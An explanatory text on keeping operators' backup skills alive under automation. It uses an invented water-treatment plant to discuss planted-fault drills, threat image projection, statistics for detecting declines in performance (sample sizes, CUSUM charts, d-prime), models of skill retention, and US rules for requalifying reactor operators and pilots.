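A team may do well in every drill because one member solves every problem. Running a drill without that person shows whether the others can cope. At the invented plant, the person left out should be the control engineer, who retires next spring and is the only one who knows why the software never washes two filters at once.

Her holidays will not provide much evidence, because with 2 disturbances a year reaching the operators, the chance of at least one during a two-week holiday is about 7%. Colleagues can also save their questions until she returns. The managers therefore need to plant a fault while she is away.

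The engineer can watch the drill without answering questions and step in if it becomes dangerous. She can also see which of her habits nobody else has picked up. The examiner lists every question the operators wanted to ask the engineer, so the plant knows what they need to learn before the spring. The examiner also notes whether the operators all turn to one other person instead.

A successful drill shows only that the others can handle that particular fault without her. If the fault was a stuck valve, the drill doesn't show whether they could handle a fault in the filters.

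### Bainbridge's warning

People often suggest keeping operators alert by giving them more signals to respond to. Bainbridge warned against creating these signals by making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. She described a study in which operators performed worse with computer assistance. They made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer added to their work.

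Her warning applies most directly to planted faults in the automation's own advice. If the dosing controller at the invented plant recommends a wrong dose every week as a test, sensible operators will start calculating every dose themselves. They will get good practice, but they might also overrule the controller during a storm it is handling correctly.

Running drills on a simulator keeps planted faults out of the real controller's record. Gan and Gan note that US rules require reactor operators to practise specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where needed. Bainbridge recommended simulators for rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. But she pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than responses to particular failures. Operators also know when they are in a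 simulator, so simulator drills cannot measure how alert they are on an ordinary shift.

Another answer is to tell operators about a planted fault as soon as it is over, as TIP does, so that they have no reason to count it against the real equipment. TIP also adds a threat to the image of the bag rather than making the X-ray machine give bad advice. Similarly, the plant could put most of its simulated faults in displayed readings and give wrong recommendations only in the simulator.

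Telling people whether a threat was planted also has side effects. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only through threat image projection (TIP) may assume a flagged bag is safe once the system shows that the item was not fictitious. Covert tests with real items help, because screeners then expect some threats to be real. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, feedback after every image was associated with a stronger shift towards reporting no target, probably because it kept reminding people that targets were rare. The plant should still tell operators when a planted fault has ended, but it does not need to confirm after every quiet shift that nothing was planted.

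The third answer is to plant few faults. This table assumes that each planted fault goes to one of the 20 operators, and that 2 real faults a year still reach them.

| Faults planted per year | Share of all faults reaching operators that are planted | Average time between planted faults for one operator |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 96% | 5 months |
| 12 | 86% | 20 months |
| 4 | 67% | 5 years |

With weekly planting, an operator who assumes that every strange reading is a drill would be right 26 times out of 27. With four a year, he would still be right two times out of three, and the managers would learn very little about him. A low rate is therefore not enough, and operators also need a firm rule to treat every fault as real until someone tells them otherwise. Bainbridge gave no figure for how many artificial failures it takes to damage trust, so the plant could start with one a month and watch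 for operators who begin to ignore or recheck everything the controller does.

### When operators learn to recognise tests

Planted faults can teach people what a test looks like. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 X-ray images from one airport to which software had added threats. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. In some, a bomb seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay in plain view on a tray, where no attacker would put it. Screeners judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it had added the threat to a bag.

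Looking for such oddities could raise screeners' scores but would not help them find a real bomb. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend placing more threats inside bags, especially cluttered ones, but keeping some on trays so that screeners don't stop looking there. They think TIP is still useful, since screeners considered most images realistic. But their study relied on what screeners could consciously recognise, and few screeners have seen a real bomb in an X-ray image.

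Repetition causes a similar problem. Hit rates rose over four years at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, but the data could not show whether screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the images, at least 10% of which the airport replaced each year. An examiner can test for familiarity by comparing scores on new faults with scores on faults that operators may have met before. If operators improve only on the old faults, they have probably learned to recognize them.

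At a plant, the signs of a drill can be much more obvious. Operators will notice if drills always happen on a Tuesday morning, or if the control engineer brings a clipboard whenever a sensor fails. If every planted fault is a stuck sensor, they will learn to check the sensors and miss the acid problem. The examiner should vary the time, the fault and the person watching, and include some faults from the less familiar parts of the knowledge list. She can also show a few operators records of real and planted faults, with the dates removed, and ask them which were planted. If they can usually tell, the drills need to be more realistic.

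### A drill at the invented plant

The managers decide to test whether operators can recognise a cloudiness sensor that has stuck at a normal value. They choose a day when rain has turned the river slightly brown, because on a clear day a steady reading would not look suspicious. The operators know that a drill will take place sometime in the next three months. The managers then plan it as follows:

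1. They limit the scope to one number on one screen. The display freezes, but the controller, the alarms and the automatic shut-down continue to receive the true reading. Nobody does maintenance that day.
2. They write a stop rule. The drill ends if the true cloudiness gets halfway to its limit, if any real alarm sounds, if the operator is about to change the dose, or after two hours.
3. The control engineer, who knows about the drill, watches the true reading from another room. She can end the drill without asking permission. The duty manager and the laboratory know too, so that they do not send out a public warning if the operator calls them.
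4. They practise restoring the display beforehand. Afterwards, the engineer restores it, and a second person compares it with a hand-held meter before signing the log.
5. The examiner records when the operator first questions the reading, what he checks and what he thinks is wrong. If he has noticed nothing after two hours, she asks him what he makes of the reading and scores that answer separately.
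6. The engineer tells the operator as soon as the drill is over. They discuss it before the end of the shift, while he can still remember what he was thinking, and record it as a drill so that nobody later counts it as a real failure.

The second half of the fifth step distinguishes an operator who was not paying attention from one who did not know how to check the sensor. A single drill cannot show how the other 19 operators would have done, and they will probably hear about it by the next morning, so the examiner should use a different fault next time or freeze the same reading again several months later, when the operators no longer expect it.

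During the debrief, the examiner also asks what made the fault hard to see. If the screen rounds cloudiness to the nearest whole number, even a working sensor can show the same value for hours. The plant would then need to change the display before it could fairly blame the operator for missing the fault.

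## How many tests it takes to detect a decline

Even if all 20 operators at the invented water-treatment plant take part in the drills and do worse as a group this year than last, the cause may be luck. The number of tests the managers need to rule out luck depends mostly on how small a decline they want to detect.

### Comparing two rounds of tests

Suppose operators used to handle 80% of disturbances successfully and now handle 60%. The managers compare a round of tests from before the fall with a round from after it. They first choose two error rates. The significance level is the chance of announcing a change when nothing has changed, and is usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a fall that really happened. A common choice is 80%, which means missing one real fall in five. The number of tests needed in each round is then

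*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*))]² / (*p* − *q*)²,

where *p* is the old success rate, *q* is the new one and *m* is their average. The two square roots measure how much luck affects the comparison, first if nothing has changed and then if the fall is real. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to 5% significance (counting changes in either direction) and 80% power. With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.6, the top of the fraction is about 3.25 and the bottom is 0.04, so the managers need 82 tests in each round.

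| Success rate falls from 80% to | Tests needed in each round | Years to collect them from 2 real disturbances a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 294 | 147 |
| 60% | 82 | 41 |
| 40% | 23 | 12 |

If the plant relied on real disturbances, it would need 41 years of data before the fall and another 41 after it. Testing each of the 20 operators on four planned scenarios would give 80 results in one round, which is almost enough. Testing each operator on one scenario would take much less time but, by the same formula, would have only about a 28% chance of detecting the fall.

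Managers who care only about a decline can use a one-sided significance test, which replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and needs 64 tests per round. They have to choose this before seeing the results, because picking the direction afterwards doubles the chance of a false alarm.

### Testing the same people twice

The formula assumes that the results are independent, but four results from one operator usually aren't. An operator who doesn't know about the acid problem will probably fail every scenario that depends on it. In the extreme case, each operator passes all four or fails all four, and 80 tests contain no more information than 20. In general, if the correlation between one operator's results is *ρ*, the 80 tests are worth

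80 / (1 + 3*ρ*)

independent ones. A correlation of 0.2 reduces them to 50.

This is a serious problem if many of the operators in the second round are new. If the same 20 people return, the examiner can compare each operator with their own earlier results, and lasting differences between operators cancel out. She can pair each scenario with an equally hard one from the earlier round. Pairs that an operator passed twice or failed twice show no change, so the comparison depends on the rest. Suppose 25% of pairs go from pass to fail and 5% go from fail to pass. The success rate has then fallen by 20 percentage points, and detecting that drop with McNemar's test, the standard method for paired results, takes about 57 pairs in total. If an operator's two results were unrelated, 32% of pairs would go from pass to fail and 12% from fail to pass, and detecting the same drop would take about 84 pairs.

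Testing more operators would not correct for badly matched scenario sets, so the plant still needs to swap the sets between groups, as it would when testing the diagnosis assistant.

### When nobody fails

A round in which every operator passes looks reassuring. But if the true failure rate is *f*, the chance that *n* independent tests all succeed is (1 − *f*)^*n*, which can be quite high even when *f* is not small. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean round would happen only 5% of the time:

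upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 20 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9%, so the managers could not rule out that operators were failing about one time in seven. An operator who passes all four of his scenarios could still have a failure rate of up to 53%. The plant would need 59 tests without a failure to lower the bound to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this bound for small drug trials in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*. In such trials, researchers may be tempted to call a treatment harmless because nobody was harmed. Researchers can also use the formula to calculate how many patients a trial needs. In the paper's example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug lose hearing permanently. If seven patients take an added protective treatment and none loses hearing,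 the researchers can be 90% confident that the rate of permanent hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%.

For more than 30 cases, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* approximates the 95% bound as 3/*n*. It also advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm. The same question applies to a round of tests at the plant with no failures. If the examiner recorded only whether the water stayed within limits, some of the 20 passes may have come from operators who never worked out what was wrong.

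### A running alarm

An annual round can leave a decline undetected for most of a year. If the plant spreads its 80 tests over the year instead, it can update a running score after each one. Hospitals do this with a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. *Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons* describes charts updated after every operation instead of a single yearly assessment. In *Assessment of operator performance during oocyte retrievals*, a fertility clinic used CUSUM to watch for declines in senior physicians' performance.

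Each result raises or lowers the sum, depending on how much more likely that result is after the fall than before it. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the scores as logarithms. The chance of a failure is 20% before the fall and 40% after it, so the plant adds ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.693 for each failure. The chance of a success drops from 80% to 60%, and ln(0.6/0.8) = −0.288, so the plant subtracts 0.288 for each success. The sum never goes below zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 3.

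| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 1.79 | 1.50 | 2.20 | 2.89 | 3.58 |

*Debate*, a discussion of how to monitor surgeons, explains that the floor at zero stops old successes from hiding a new decline. Without the floor, 30 passes in a row would take the sum to −8.6, and it would take about 12 extra failures to bring it back to zero.

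Two averages show how well the alarm works: how many tests it takes to sound after a real fall, and how many tests pass between false alarms when nothing has changed. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses an approximation by the statistician Siegmund, chosen mainly for its simplicity. If *h* is the limit, its basic form gives

- tests to an alarm after the fall ≈ (*h* − 1 + e^(−*h*)) / 0.105
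- tests between false alarms ≈ (e^*h* − *h* − 1) / 0.0915.

At a 60% success rate, the scores average 0.4 × 0.693 − 0.6 × 0.288, or +0.105 per test. At 80%, they average −0.0915. With an alarm limit of 3, the approximation gives about 20 tests to an alarm at the 60% rate and about 176 tests between false alarms at the 80% rate.

Both figures are too low because this basic approximation assumes that the sum stops at exactly 3. The sum jumps past 3, as it does in the table, so the limit is harder to reach than the approximation assumes. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, calculate the averages in a way that avoids this error. They divide the chart into cycles, each of which starts at zero and ends when the sum either drops back to zero or sets off the alarm. The average number of tests to an alarm is the average length of a cycle divided by the chance that a cycle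 ends in an alarm.

| | Average cycle | Chance that a cycle ends in an alarm | Tests to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate still 80% | 2.5 tests | 0.91% | About 275 |
| Success rate down to 60% | 5.4 tests | 23% | About 23 |

At 80 tests a year, the plant would detect the fall after three or four months on average and would have a false alarm about every three and a half years. If it charted only real disturbances, detection would take more than 11 years. The plant also needs one chart for the whole group, because an operator who takes four tests a year would need nearly six years to take 23 tests.

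A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but a slower response. By the simple approximation, detecting a decline takes 20 tests with a limit of 3 and 29 with a limit of 4, while the gap between false alarms grows from 176 tests to 542. *Sentinel lymph node biopsy for breast cancer using methylene blue dye* bases its limit on the chosen error rates, which for 5% significance and 80% power gives ln(0.8/0.05), or 2.77, on the plant's scale. However, the 5% applies to a single statistical test that ends with a decision, whereas a chart that runs for years will eventually give a false alarm whatever its limit.

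Simulation is a safer way to set the limit. *Quantitative and individualized assessment of the learning curve in preoperative planning*, a study of two trainees, set its limit by simulating 10,000 series of 120 procedures. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes free software for building control charts.

The alarm also depends on the managers knowing the old success rate. If they estimated 80% from a round of 80 tests, the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error, is about 4.5 points, so the true rate could easily have been 75% all along. By the simple approximation, false alarms would then come about every 76 tests instead of every 176. A gradual decline would also set off the alarm later than a sudden one, because the scores almost cancel out while the success rate is passing through 70%.

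The scores above apply when all scenarios are equally difficult, but the method in *Debate* adjusts them for each scenario's difficulty. If a good operator has a chance *f* of failing a scenario, a failure scores ln(*R*/(1 − *f* + *Rf*)) and a success scores ln(1/(1 − *f* + *Rf*)), where *R* is the factor by which the decline multiplies the odds of failure. When the failure rate rises from 20% to 40%, the odds go from 1:4 to 2:3, so *R* is 2.67.

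| Scenario | Good operators who fail | Score for a failure | Score for a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% | +0.90 | −0.08 |
| Average | 20% | +0.69 | −0.29 |
| Hard | 50% | +0.37 | −0.61 |

Failing an easy scenario is stronger evidence of decline than failing a hard one, and passing an easy one is almost no evidence either way. Scores that reflect this let the examiner use harder scenarios without setting off the alarm just because more people fail them.

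### Why false alarms have to count

Pass rates work when every scenario contains a fault. When operators have to decide whether there is a fault, the examiner also needs to include scenarios without one. Otherwise, an operator could get full marks by reporting a fault every time.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", combines the two kinds of case:

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

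The hit rate is the share of faulty cases the operator reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases he reports as faulty. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(20%) is −0.84. An operator who is guessing has a d′ of 0, however often he reports a fault.

| Operator's results | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
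|---|---|---|---|
| At the first test | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
| Later, if he has become more cautious | 60% | 8% | 1.66 |
| Later, if he distinguishes faults less well | 60% | 20% | 1.09 |
| If he reports almost everything | 95% | 90% | 0.36 |

The second and third rows show the same fall in hits, from 80% to 60%. In the second, the operator can still tell faulty cases from sound ones but needs more evidence before reporting a fault, as people do when faults are rare. Only the third row shows a loss of sensitivity. An examiner who recorded only hits could not distinguish these two cases, and would rank the operator in the last row above everyone else.

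The formula assumes that the evidence for sound and faulty cases follows two bell curves of equal width. Gan and Gan suggest checking this by plotting *z*(hit rate) against *z*(false-alarm rate) as people become more or less willing to report a fault. If the slope of the plot is not 1, the examiner needs a version of the measure that allows unequal widths.

### Measuring people with and without the checker

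Gan and Gan build a model of human checking on d′. In it, an organisation relies on an automated checker that sometimes becomes unavailable, and its staff have to detect a particular kind of error without it. The model makes these assumptions:

- Evidence comes from three independent sources: what people without special training would notice, what trained people add (their capability), and what the checker adds. The three amounts add up in units of d′ squared.
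- People keep their false-alarm rate fixed, at 5% in the main example.
- A fixed share of capability survives each period, and new practice or training adds to it later.
- The organisation knows when the checker has failed, and errors are no more common then than at other times.

If the sources really do add up, an organisation can measure each of them with ordinary detection tests. Gan and Gan propose the following protocol:

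1. Specify the errors people must detect and the information they would still have without the checker.
2. Test people without the checker on new cases, both faulty and sound, whose correct answers someone has established independently.
3. Test the same people with the checker.
4. Score the checker on its own with the same cases.
5. Repeat the tests later, keeping records of how much each person has practised and trained.
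6. Find out how long it takes to train someone or bring in help.

One organisation in the model detects 50% of errors without its checker and 91.1% with it. At a 5% false-alarm rate, d′ is 1.645 without the checker and 2.993 with it. The checker therefore raises d′² from 2.71 to 8.96, an increase of 6.25. Untrained people would have a d′² of 0.25, and staff capability supplies the other 2.46 of the 2.71.

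In this example, the checker also scores 6.25 on its own, so people are using all the evidence it provides. If they detected only 80% of errors with it, their d′ squared would be 6.18, and the checker would be adding only 3.47. The shortfall could mean that people defer to the checker instead of combining its evidence with their own, which would be a sign of automation bias. It could also mean that the two sources of evidence overlap, or that the checker gives only a pass or fail, with no level of confidence. If the checker's own score falls on new cases, the checker has begun to fail silently.

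An organisation can set a target in the same units. To detect 90% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate without the checker, people need a d′ of *z*(95%) + *z*(90%), or 2.926. Its square is 8.56, so they need a capability of 8.31, more than three times what the organisation in the example has.

Tests have to be large to detect a decline. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of d′ at this organisation's level is about 0.25. If the measured d′ is 1.645, the true value could plausibly be from about 1.2 to 2.1. Most of the uncertainty comes from the sound cases, because false alarms are rare. Using 400 sound cases instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 0.16. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases in each test, two results would have to differ by about 0.7 before the examiner could rule out chance.

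No operator at the invented plant will sit through 200 cases for each test. The examiner could instead give each of the 20 operators five faulty and five sound cases and pool the results, but the pooled results would describe the group and give very little information about any individual. Pooling also tends to lower the measured d′ if some operators report faults much more readily than others, so the examiner should pool the results the same way every year.

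### Estimating how fast capability fades

The retention rate is the share of capability that survives one period without practice or training. If *y* is a person's capability, measured as unaided d′ squared minus the untrained baseline, then

next *y* = retention rate × current *y* + what practice and training add.

A person whose score falls from 2.46 to 2.09 after a year without practice has kept 85% of it. For a real workforce, Gan and Gan suggest using regression to find the retention rate that best predicts later scores from earlier scores and training records. If the tests are two years apart, the estimate is the square of the yearly rate, so keeping 72% over two years means keeping about 85% a year.

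The equation has to include practice because practice can hide forgetting. At the plant, the five operators whom the managers leave out of the yearly test would help separate the effects of practice and forgetting.

Noise in the test scores makes the ordinary regression underestimate retention. People who were lucky on the first test tend to do worse on the second (regression to the mean), which flattens the relationship between the two scores. If only 70% of the variation in the first scores reflects real differences between people, a true retention rate of 85% will look like about 60% (0.7 × 0.85), and the managers would think that operators were forgetting far faster than they are.

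Gan and Gan's solution is to split the first test into two random halves and use one half to correct for the luck in the other:

retention rate = covariance(later score, half B) / covariance(half A, half B).

Covariance measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together. Luck on half A has nothing to do with luck on half B, so only lasting differences between people contribute to either covariance. If the two covariances are 0.68 and 0.80, the estimated retention rate is 85%. (With practice records included, the calculation is longer but works the same way.)

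The correction removes the bias, but it doesn't make up for too few tests. In Gan and Gan's example, one test of 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures d′ squared with a standard error of about 0.8, while a period without practice lowers it by only 0.37. Even if the plant's five untested operators each worked through that many cases, their average would have a standard error of about 0.36, nearly as large as a single year's loss, so the plant couldn't reliably detect that loss. After three years the loss would be about 0.95, which the plant might just detect. Organisations with small staffs will probably have to pool their results with others or wait several years, and until then any retention rate they use is an assumption.

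### A better checker with weaker people behind it

Gan and Gan also use their model to ask how much human skill an organisation would choose to maintain. In the model, the organisation pays for practice and training, bears the full cost of every error it misses, and plans ahead to keep the combined cost as low as possible. They compare three versions of the model that differ only in how informative the checker is.

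| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Capability | Errors detected with the checker | Errors detected when it first fails | Errors detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker detects almost all errors while the checker works, but barely a fifth when it first fails. These results come from a model with invented parameters, and nobody has observed them in a real organisation. The failure in the table also happens at the worst moment, after the checker has worked for a long time.

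The best checker alone contributes 16 units of d′ squared. Adding the baseline of 0.25 and the staff's 0.48 gives 16.73, which corresponds to a d′ of 4.09 and 99.3% detection. If the organisation trained its staff from 0.48 to the intermediate level of 2.46, detection with the checker would rise only to 99.6%, so the training would seem almost worthless on a normal day. Without the checker, the same training would raise detection from 21.5% to 50%, but interruptions are too rare in the model for this benefit to justify the training.

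Unlike the managers in the accounting firm, who became complacent and did not see the loss coming, nobody in the model is complacent or surprised. Over the long run, the organisation with the best checker also misses fewer errors than the one with the weakest, 8.8% compared with 15.0%. During interruptions it misses more, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm errors do during an interruption. An organisation that cannot accept it could set a minimum level of unaided detection. In the model, guaranteeing at least 50% at all times adds about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the best checker.

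An easier response during an interruption is to accept more false alarms. If the staff behind the best checker let their false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20%, they would detect 50.6% of errors at the start of the interruption without becoming more skilled. At the invented plant, this would mean closing the intake at the first suspicion of trouble, which is reasonable as long as the storage tank lasts.

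The result depends heavily on the assumption that a better checker reduces the benefit of human skill while the checker is working. Some tools increase that benefit, because only an expert can make full use of what they show, and the result may not hold for them. Gan and Gan acknowledge that such tools exist, and their protocol can test whether a checker helps skilled people more than unskilled ones. The model also assumes that skill fades at a steady rate and that the organisation can rebuild it quickly. To find out whether real organisations behave this way, Gan and Gan propose introducing a checker to different teams in random order and repeatedly testing all of them without it.

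### The reserve rule

A manager may answer all this by promising to retrain people if the automation ever fails. But retraining takes time, and people may go on forgetting in the meantime. Gan and Gan calculate how much capability an organisation needs at the start:

starting level ≥ required level / (retention rate)^(*L* − 1),

where *L* is the number of periods before new training or other help takes effect.

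In their example, the required level is 1, staff lose 10% of their level each period, and help arrives after four periods. Staff lose 10% three times between the first period and the fourth, so their starting level has to be 1/0.9³, or about 1.372.

| Starting level | First period | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 |
| 1.372 | 1.372 | 1.235 | 1.111 | 1.000 |

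An organisation that only just meets the requirement when the checker fails will be below it one period later. If help took eight periods instead of four, the organisation would have to start at 2.09. Training already under way reduces the reserve needed. If a trainee who adds 0.2 is due to qualify in the third period, a starting level of 1.125 is enough.

These levels are in units of d′ squared, so staff with 37% more capability do not detect 37% more errors. Suppose the requirement is to detect 50% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate, which takes a capability of 2.46. The starting level is 2.46 × 1.372, or about 3.37, and the staff would detect about 60% of errors on the first day. The managers could therefore set 60% as the pass mark for the group's unaided test.

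The loss rate and the length of a period are hypothetical. The rule also assumes that people gain nothing from doing the work by hand during an outage, which is pessimistic if they get feedback on their mistakes. A short outage needs hardly any reserve, because people forget very little in a day. The rule matters most when the automation is gone for months, as it was at the accounting firm, where staff took about two years to recover their skills.

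## Interpreting a warning and auditing the monitoring

Suppose the running chart at the invented water-treatment plant signals an alarm in October. The plant's 20 operators are probably doing worse as a group, but the managers don't know why. To choose the right response, they need to look at who failed, on which items and under what conditions.

### What the pattern of scores suggests

| Pattern | Likely cause | Follow-up test |
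|---|---|---|
| An operator fails without warning but passes after reviewing the material | Slow recall | Give a new case without warning a month later, and time how long the operator needs with the manual |
| He passes when he has all the readings, but fails when he has to find out the plant's state himself | Poor situation awareness | Pause a simulator run and ask for current values, then turn the screens back on and ask for a prediction |
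| He fails only when the automation gives wrong advice | Automation bias | Give similar cases with no advice, right advice and wrong advice |
| Nearly everyone fails the same item | A change to the plant, or a bad question | Check the answer key against the plant and its record of changes |
| Only people hired after the automation arrived fail | Understanding that never formed | Compare their first-month answers, then teach the item and test them on a new case |
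| Former manual operators do worse the longer they have gone without practice | Disuse | Give them one practice session and test them on a new case |

An operator who passes after reviewing the manual may have been reminded of something he knew, or he may have found the answer there. The time he needed helps to show which. If Operator C works out the acid problem after ten minutes with the manual and a newcomer needs a whole afternoon, C has probably kept most of the knowledge. Ten minutes is also acceptable in a storm that allows two hours to respond, provided C realises that he needs the manual. If a cloudiness sensor were stuck at a normal value, he would have no reason to open the manual.

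An operator may have poor situation awareness because of the screens or the handover. The examiner can repeat the simulator run after giving the operator a proper five-minute briefing. If the operator then passes, the plant should improve its handovers before sending him for more training.

The test for automation bias needs the version without advice, because operators who follow wrong advice may have no better basis for a decision. Suppose each of the 20 operators takes three cases of equal difficulty, and the examiner varies which case comes with which advice.

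| Operators who pass, out of 20 | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 16 | 19 | 9 |
| Result B | 9 | 19 | 8 |

In result A, most operators can solve the problem alone, but seven more fail with wrong advice than with no advice. In result B, wrong advice makes hardly any difference because most operators do not know the answer. Both groups look excellent when the advice is right. A manager who tested only with wrong advice would get nearly the same score from both and could not tell which group needed teaching.

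When nearly everyone fails an item, the wrong answers help show why. If 17 of the 20 operators give the same wrong answer, and it was right before the plant changed coagulant, they have not caught up with the change. If their answers have nothing in common, the question is probably unclear. The control engineer can check by answering it without seeing the answer key.

Newcomers may fail because they have had less recent practice, not because they never learned the process. To check this, the examiner can compare them with veterans who have gone just as long without dosing by hand. If the veterans pass, a lack of recent practice cannot fully explain the newcomers' failures.

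A pattern in one person's results can easily be luck. An operator who has a 60% chance of passing any test on the acid problem, with or without review, has a 24% chance (0.4 × 0.6) of failing the first test and passing the second. If all 20 operators were like this, about five would appear to have slow recall even though review made no difference, and about five others would pass first and then fail. The managers should therefore compare the two counts. If twelve operators improve and two get worse, luck is an unlikely explanation, since it would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1.3% of the time. They should also have some operators take the second test without review, because people often do better on a second attempt.

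### Choosing a response

Practice suits operators who have forgotten something they once did well. Operators who can carry out the remedy but can't tell when to use it need diagnosis exercises, with cases that look alike but have different causes. Newcomers who never understood the process need to dose by hand before they supervise the controller, as the US Army researchers who studied Patriot suggested.

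Rotation helps when enough operators have the knowledge but are poorly spread across shifts. At the invented plant, only six operators understand the acid problem, and on 48% of nights neither operator on shift does. Suppose the managers divide the 20 operators into ten pairs that share the nights equally, with no two of the six in the same pair. Four pairs still have nobody who understands the problem, so 40% of nights remain uncovered. To cover every night, the plant has to teach at least four more operators.

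Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, so the plant needs to redesign the screen. It could make operators enter their own dose before the screen shows the controller's. It could also plot dose and cloudiness together, so that operators can easily see when a rising dose is making the water cloudier. The managers would then have to repeat the test with wrong advice to find out whether the new screen works.

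For some failures, automatic shutdown is better than training. The software could close the intake after three dose increases have each made the water cloudier, which would give the night shift time to find help.

The managers could also stop claiming that people are the backup, but they would then need another backup. Gan and Gan list some alternatives, such as a second automated checker, a safe way to delay the decision or suspend the service, or outside experts who can arrive in time. With one of these in place, an organisation may need little or no human reserve.

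US nuclear regulation has a formal version of this choice, in *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. A commercial plant qualifies as such a facility only if it meets its safety criteria without relying on anyone to limit the effects of an accident. Its safety features must not need manual operation when equipment fails, and no credible human error may disable them. The regulator must accept all this when it approves the plant's licence. The invented plant could meet a similar standard only until its storage tank was empty.

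### How long a refresher lasts

Managers who choose retraining need to know how much understanding it restores and how soon it wears off. Gan and Gan cite research on safety-critical professions in which retention depended on initial training, practice or refreshers, and task complexity. They also cite a 2011 comparison from medical education, in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. These findings are a good reason to prefer exercises to lectures, but managers can't tell from them when the invented plant's operators will need another refresher on the acid problem.

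The accounting firm recovered slowly, and in the experiment by Casner and colleagues, pilots with relevant refresher training did no better than the rest. These results are not encouraging, but neither case measured people just before and after a refresher, so they don't give a rate of recovery.

Managers can estimate how quickly their own operators forget by testing them on new cases before the refresher, a week after it and six months after it. Suppose 30% pass beforehand, 80% after a week and 55% after six months. The gain has halved, from 50 points to 25. If it keeps halving every six months, the pass rate will drop to 60% about four and a half months after each refresher, so managers who want at least 60% should repeat it every four months.

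However, the 55% pass rate is 11 of 20 operators, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 77%, so four months is a starting guess. As with the yearly test, the managers should leave a few operators out of the six-month test and test them later.

### What existing rules count and what they test

Some rules are based on how much practice people get, and others on tests of what they can do. eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses* contains the US rules for reactor operators as of August 2026. For airline pilots, eCFR's *Pilot qualification* covers recent experience as of July 2026, and LegalFix's *Proficiency checks* gives the requirement for captains that took effect in March 2019.

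| Who | Practice the rules count | Ability the rules test |
|---|---|---|
| US reactor operators | At least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter | A written examination in each requalification programme, which lasts up to 24 months, and an operating test every year |
| Reactor operators who have done too few shifts | At least 40 hours of shift work under supervision | No extra test, but the plant certifies that their qualifications are current |
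| US airline pilots | Three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within 90 days | For captains, a proficiency check within 12 months, plus another check or a simulator course within six |
| Airline pilots who have done too few take-offs and landings | Three take-offs and landings under supervision | A check pilot certifies that they are proficient |

The shift rule for reactor operators is in section 55.53 of Title 10 of the US regulations. An operator who falls short of the quarterly minimum has to spend the 40 hours in the position they are returning to, and those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all the required shift handovers. This would help the operator catch up on the state of the plant. But an operator could meet the minimum on quiet shifts without diagnosing a single fault.

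The operating test in Section 55.59 requires operators to show that they understand the necessary actions and can carry them out. The section also lists 27 operations and failures for the training programme to cover, 12 of them every year and 15 every two years. The yearly items include loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and the others include a malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. Operators can practise on a simulator, and senior operators get credit for directing others. The list does not bind every plant, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can approve a differently designed programme.

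Plants usually write and run these examinations themselves, although the NRC may hold its own instead. Federal Register (1994) describes an earlier version of the rules, which required every operator to pass an examination run by the NRC during each six-year licence. The present rules rely more on plants to test their own staff honestly.

A returning pilot faces a more demanding check than a returning reactor operator does. The supervised flights must include a take-off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and a landing from an instrument approach at the lowest limits the airline may use. The check pilot can also require further manoeuvres. But the ordinary 90-day rule lets pilots do every take-off and landing in a simulator.

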